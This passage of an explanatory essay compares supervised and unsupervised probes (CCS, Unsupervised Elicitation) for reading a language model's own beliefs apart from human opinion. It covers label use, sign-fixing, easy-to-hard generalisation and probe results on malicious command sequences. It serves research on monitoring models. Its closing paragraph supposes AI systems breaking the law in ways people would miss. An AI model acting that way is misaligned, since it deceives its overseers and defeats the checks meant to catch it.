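Nobody can score a probe on questions without known answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore withheld the answers to the hard questions from the probe but kept them for scoring. They acknowledged that if they used questions that human experts really struggle with, they would have nothing to measure against. This design is sensible, but it limits the conclusion, because the truth on every test question is also what a well-informed person believes. A probe that read the opinion of well-informed people would have earned the same score.

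The models learned Alice's task from correct answers, so people's labels also helped produce the knowledge that the probes found. No one could provide such labels for questions beyond anyone's ability to answer.

A closer substitute is a task that people do badly even though the correct answers are on record. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one on which pretrained models do far better than people. Five annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but only 60% of these were right on the test set and 53.8% on the training examples. On such a task, the labellers' beliefs are wrong often enough for researchers to see whether a probe follows those beliefs or the truth. The task is still a proxy, since somebody knows the answers, but it tests the premise about human belief more directly than Bob does.

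### How much supervision an unsupervised method uses

CCS needs a good deal of human help, although both arguments treat "supervised" and "unsupervised" as opposites. Somebody has to write the contrast pairs and fix the sign, and Burns and colleagues fixed the sign using the test set's labels. Choosing the layer can also involve labels. Canavan and colleagues used the layer at which CCS had performed best on an unmodified set of mathematics problems, and measuring that performance requires known answers.

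It takes few labels to determine a probe's sign, meaning which of its two groups contains the true statements. If a probe sorts 90% of statements into the right group, a single labelled statement gives the correct sign with probability 0.9, and the majority of three gives it with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. CCS, which trains without labels, sometimes worked after training on one contrast pair. Training a probe with labels can require nearly as few, since Liu and colleagues found that ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

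Paul Christiano made a similar point in response to Burns. If truth has a very simple encoding, such as a single direction, then a labelled probe with a complexity penalty should find it too. How simple the encoding is compared with the alternatives matters more than whether the method uses labels. He thought that adding any available labels could only help, but that a method that works only with labels has probably overfitted.

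The remaining difference is which questions the labels cover. Labels on easy questions, however many, can't rule out a feature that differs from truth only on hard ones. Burns proposed ruling out human opinion by using questions too hard for people. On those questions, a feature for what people would say should give a score near 0.5, while one for the model's own belief should give a confident score. This could work where people know that they don't know the answer, but it would not work for the diamond in the vault, where the camera has fooled people into being confidently wrong.

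Canavan and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on unlabelled hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on labelled easy ones. They hoped that the hard examples would reveal which features are prominent and the easy labels would exclude the wrong ones. The combination sometimes outperformed either loss alone, but not reliably.

In the same study, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B was trained only on easy labels, those for Marks and Tegmark's statements that one number is larger than another. It separated safe from malicious sequences of computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the available commands were safe. On the 8B model the probe reached only 0.67. It also shared a weakness with every other method, which was that on a mixture of mathematics and political value judgements it was about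 as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics.

Burns and Samuel Marks, who worked on opposite sides of the label question, later helped to develop a different unsupervised method. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, let a pretrained model label a dataset itself and then fine-tune it on those labels. They search for the set of labels y that maximises a weighted combination of logical consistency and

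Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other examples with their labels)

The method favors labels that the model can predict from one another, which encourages the labels to reflect one concept. It also applies simple consistency rules, such as that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be correct. With Llama 3 models, the method matched fine-tuning on the datasets' own labels and beat fine-tuning on crowdsourced human labels on mathematics, common misconceptions and the helpfulness of replies.

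The result on misconceptions is some evidence that the method does not just reproduce popular opinion, though the model's training data may have included corrections of those misconceptions. The result also shows that good performance does not always require labels. But the method relies on the model's output probabilities, which Burns and colleagues avoided in 2022 because models learn these probabilities by imitating human text.

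The method also depends on how prominent a concept is in the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects a poem's quality with the sun. They note that people still have to describe the task. The description indicates which concept to look for, much as labels do, and it can fail in the same way if the concept people have in mind is not the one the model applies most readily.

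Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed. If an unsupervised method had to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss, nobody could test it on known cases of that kind, and people might discover that it was inadequate only after a serious failure. A probe trained on easy labels would have the same problem.
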